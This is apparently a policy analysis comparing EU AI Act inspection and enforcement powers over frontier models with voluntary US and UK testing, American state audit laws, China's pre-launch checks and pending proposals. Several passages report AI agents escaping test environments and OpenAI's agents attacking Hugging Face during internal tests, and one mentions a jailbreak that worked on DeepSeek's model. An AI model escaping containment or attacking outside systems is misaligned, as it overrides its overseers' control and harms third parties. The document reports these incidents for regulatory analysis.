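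The Commission would normally start with documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets it request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. *Article 93* then lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

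The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The maximum under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the article applies the 3% ceiling to these breaches too.

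The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026). The Commission can demand source code, model weights, access to the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It sets the deadline and can specify how fast the model must respond. UK AISI, by contrast, has no right to more time than a developer offers.

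The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logs that would record the Commission's testing. This helps keep test questions secret, because the developer would have no record of them. But if the model ran on the developer's servers, the Commission would have to trust that the logs were off.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to test models. When judging their independence, it has to consider any owners, managers or staff they share with developers, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the past 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission would have trouble finding anyone, because many people who can test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. Christoph already considers the pool of qualified evaluators thin.

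Suppose the scientific panel warns that a model on sale in Europe gives people effective help making a toxin. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission gives the developer ten days to provide a version without safeguards. If tests confirm the danger, the Commission can ask for stronger safeguards. The developer may offer to fix the problem during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June 2026 served a similar purpose.

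The Commission can keep a model off the market by an interim decision before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept Fable 5 off the market in much the same way, but European law gives the Commission this power explicitly.

Developers have more protection than they had against Lutnick's letter. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. It can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. That court can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to the passage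 of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

### Models that are not yet on the market

These powers are much less useful before a model is released. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during this kind of internal test. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico expects this broad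 reading to lead to a legal fight.

If the official's reading is right, the Commission gets involved only after a model has escaped. That may be enough to punish a careless developer, but it is too late to prevent the escape. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents might also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then examine both the damage and how the company had prepared for its tests.

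The Commission should at least know which models are coming. Article 52 of the Act requires a developer to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criteria for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer may know this months before launch, but notifying the Commission doesn't give its testers a copy of the model.

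### The code of practice on outside testing

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but does not clearly require developers to use outside experts for this.

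The firmer demand is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories should bring in qualified, independent evaluators for their risk assessment, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The evaluators can be private, so a company can follow the code without showing its model to a government.

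The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that sign and send them fewer requests for information, but it has not promised them anything as definite as immunity. Christoph reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Meta, the most prominent company that has not, is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

### The first four months of European enforcement

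The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

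The Commission sent one set of questions about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. So it has begun to check whether outsiders test the most capable models, but part of its first effort concerned copyright.

The Commission's language has been stronger than its actions. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was still building the secure test environments where it wants to examine models itself.

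On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A legal duty to report can't reveal incidents that a company has missed, and Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

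Headlines in October had described the Commission's questions as an investigation. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining the power to evaluate models, the Commission had therefore not yet used it on either company.

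ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). American and British testers had examined Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, before its launch. Voluntary arrangements thus gave two governments earlier access to this generation of models than the EU got, even though the EU already had a law. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect when Anthropic released the models.

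Four months is also too short to judge an enforcement agency. Christoph compares the AI Office's work with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. The AI Office has fewer staff for a technically harder job. In a report that Christoph cites, the organisation Pour Demain recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

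### Disclosure and audits in the American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template, after New York amended its law to match California's more closely.

All three laws require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell state officials about critical safety incidents. A developer generally has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

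None of the three laws provides for state employees to test a model. They mainly require companies to disclose what they do. A company may have to explain how it uses outside evaluators, which makes it harder to hide that it uses none, but this doesn't give the state a copy of the model. Akerman compares the Illinois law with federal securities law, under which companies must inform investors but the government doesn't decide which shares are good investments.

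Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an annual audit. It became the first state to do so when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. These developers must hire an independent auditor and, according to DLA Piper (2026), give the auditor all necessary materials. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* adds that the law sets rules for publishing the results. Wilson Sonsini notes that the framework and audit provisions take effect in a second phase, separate from the provisions that start in January.

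Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from requiring companies to describe their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. That is partly right. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, which is useful because nobody in California or New York has a clear way to verify this. But a company that promises to test each new model's hacking ability with 50 questions from a public quiz would keep its promise by asking all 50, even though UK AISI would learn very little from the test.

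Government testers measure how dangerous a model is, while auditors check whether the company did what it said it would. Auditors may look at years of records that government testers never see, including decisions about models used only inside the company. But testers may find a jailbreak that the company's careful process missed, so an audit is a poor replacement for a test.

The laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which covers practically every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A small state inspection office might struggle to examine all those companies. Requiring developers to hire an auditor puts most of the cost on them.

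### China's assessment before launch

China has the clearest example of a compulsory check before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. If a service is open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This covers ordinary chatbots but not research models that a company keeps from the public.

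The provider tests the service first. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, listed 31 risks in five groups, including violating "core socialist values", discrimination and infringing personal rights. The provider had to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

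Officials can test the service too. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were asking companies' models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. If a service breaks the rules, regulators can order the provider to fix the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend the service.

A 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That might be tolerable for rudeness or factual mistakes, but a single correct recipe for a nerve agent could be disastrous. The scheme was designed for content that Chinese censors worry about, while British and American testers use hacking ranges and laboratory questions to check for a different danger.

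DeepSeek offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, so these rules apply to it. Yet CAISI found in 2025 that a common jailbreak usually worked even on DeepSeek's most secure model. CAISI tested downloaded models without the filters that the company may add to its own service, so the chatbot may still have passed its assessment. But the finding shows that a country can require checks before release while its developers publish models that are easy to misuse.

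### Proposals in Washington and London

Congress has not given the US centre a permanent legal mandate. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have written the centre into law and kept its testing voluntary. The bill cleared a committee but lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. This would be much closer to licensing, which the June 2026 order ruled out for its own framework. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has extensive classified knowledge, but the bill would bypass the existing centre at NIST.

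The newer proposal relies on private inspectors. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", DLA Piper reports. Large developers would hire independent verification organisations, which the federal government would license and oversee, to audit them. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Licensing would correct a weakness of the White House accord, which lets a company pick any auditor, but the auditor would still depend on its client for income.

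Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the British government promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models. It had delayed those plans by February 2025, and no such law has followed. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely pass without government support. A British law would also be limited in practice because most leading developers are American. Parliament could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, but the company could then launch there later than elsewhere.

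### The two kinds of inspection compared

The EU's scheme is the best comparison for voluntary testing because it gives a government the legal right to examine a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

| | Voluntary testing in the US and UK | Inspection under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer's agreement, usually before a launch | Insufficient information, or a suspected systemic risk |
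| Right of access | None; the developer decides which version to share | Whatever suits the evaluation, up to model weights and employee-level access |
| Timing | Often before release, for days or weeks | Mainly once the model is on the EU market; the Commission sets the deadline |
| Sanction | None in the published terms, but officials may turn to other laws | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
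| Publication | Officials decide; developers' rights are unpublished | No duty in these articles to publish an evaluation; business secrets protected |
| Appeal | No set procedure, though the developer can refuse the test | Written reply before a fine, then the Court of Justice |
| Changing or ending it | Either side can withdraw; officials can redirect or close the testing body | New EU legislation |

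As the rows on access and timing show, the Commission can obtain far more than UK AISI can, but probably later. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, a week of limited access beforehand is more useful than full access a month afterwards, because nobody can recall the copies. If the model stays on the developer's servers, deeper access after release is more useful, because the Commission can still have the model changed or withdrawn.

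The law makes less difference to publication than one might expect. The Commission could complete a thorough evaluation and never publish the results. A citizen who wants to know how a new model performed may still learn more from UK AISI, which has no legal powers.

### Whether a law lasts longer

Supporters of legislation argue that it would protect inspection if the government changed or a company changed its mind. This is true in one respect. President Trump could revoke Biden's reporting requirements on his first day in office, whereas the EU can change the AI Act only if the European Parliament and the member states agree.

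The EU has already changed the AI Act once. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included delays to parts of the Act, and the amended text was in force by late July 2026. High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, got until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned. The rules for such systems inside regulated products moved to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The date for the powers over general-purpose models did not change. The majority that supported the delays needed about eight months to get them into law, which is slow compared with deleting a web page but fast for a law that had barely begun to apply.

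Politicians can also stop or weaken a law before it takes effect. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits of the largest developers. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after an agreement to reduce the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and is trivial for the leading companies.

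The federal government could also undermine state laws. Congress can pre-empt them, either by replacing them with a federal law or by forbidding states to regulate the subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order can't cancel a state law by itself, but years of litigation could discourage a state from enforcing one.

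Even a law that survives all this can do little if nobody enforces it. Developers will worry about the Commission's power to recall a model only as long as they think the Commission might use it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement in November, which suggests they did not take it for granted.

Nobody can yet show from experience that statutory inspection of frontier models lasts longer than voluntary inspection. California's law has been in force for less than a year, the EU's powers for about four months, and the audits in Illinois have not begun. The voluntary tests have a longer record. A law does change how an inspection scheme ends, because legislators have to vote in public to repeal it, whereas officials can end a memorandum without anyone outside finding out.

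### Whether voluntary testing adapts faster

UK AISI can build a new cyber range when models beat the old one, without legislators' approval. A statute that described the tests would soon be out of date. China's fixed question banks have this problem, as do the American states' thresholds, which apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed that figure today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be far behind the frontier, and regulators could waste much of their time on them.

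But a law doesn't have to name any tests. The EU regulation lets the Commission choose the form of access that suits each evaluation, so its testers could adopt a new technique as quickly as UK AISI does. The argument for flexibility is therefore an objection to badly drafted laws more than to legal inspection itself. It also doesn't account for the time that voluntary inspectors lose in negotiations. UK AISI can design a new test in a month, but it can't run the test properly if the developer won't supply a version of the model without safeguards.

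A better argument for voluntary testing is that companies may be more candid. In 2025 OpenAI showed UK AISI a good deal of how its safeguards worked. A company might share less, and send every message through its lawyers, if the same people could fine it 3% of its turnover. An official said in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers, but developers will know that the office is both tester and enforcer.

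A hybrid could keep some of the advantages of both voluntary and legally required inspection. Legislators could require developers to give a testing body access to the version without safeguards for a minimum number of days, and let the body's scientists choose the tests. A separate regulator could impose the fines, so that engineers would have less reason to be wary of the testers. The testers would still have to tell the regulator about serious dangers, and companies would take that into account, but the testers could report routine weaknesses only to the engineers who fix them.

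The EU's code and the Illinois audit are hybrids of another kind, in which the law enforces methods that companies largely develop themselves. This uses their expertise but leaves them a lot of control. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still partly decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, so the AI Office could compare companies without forcing them all to make the same ones.

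Making companies' own promises enforceable also gives their lawyers good reason to recommend promising less. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine may fail its audit, while one that promises three and runs three will pass. Many published frameworks are already vague about major decisions, and an auditor can check very little about a promise to consider something. Legislators could keep companies from promising too little by setting a legal minimum, such as outside testing of every new frontier model with its safeguards removed, and letting companies promise more.

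Access is the part of voluntary inspection that a law could fix most easily. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to host private evaluators in a similar way, so the idea is technically plausible. A legal right to be there would let evaluators stay when their findings became inconvenient for the developer.
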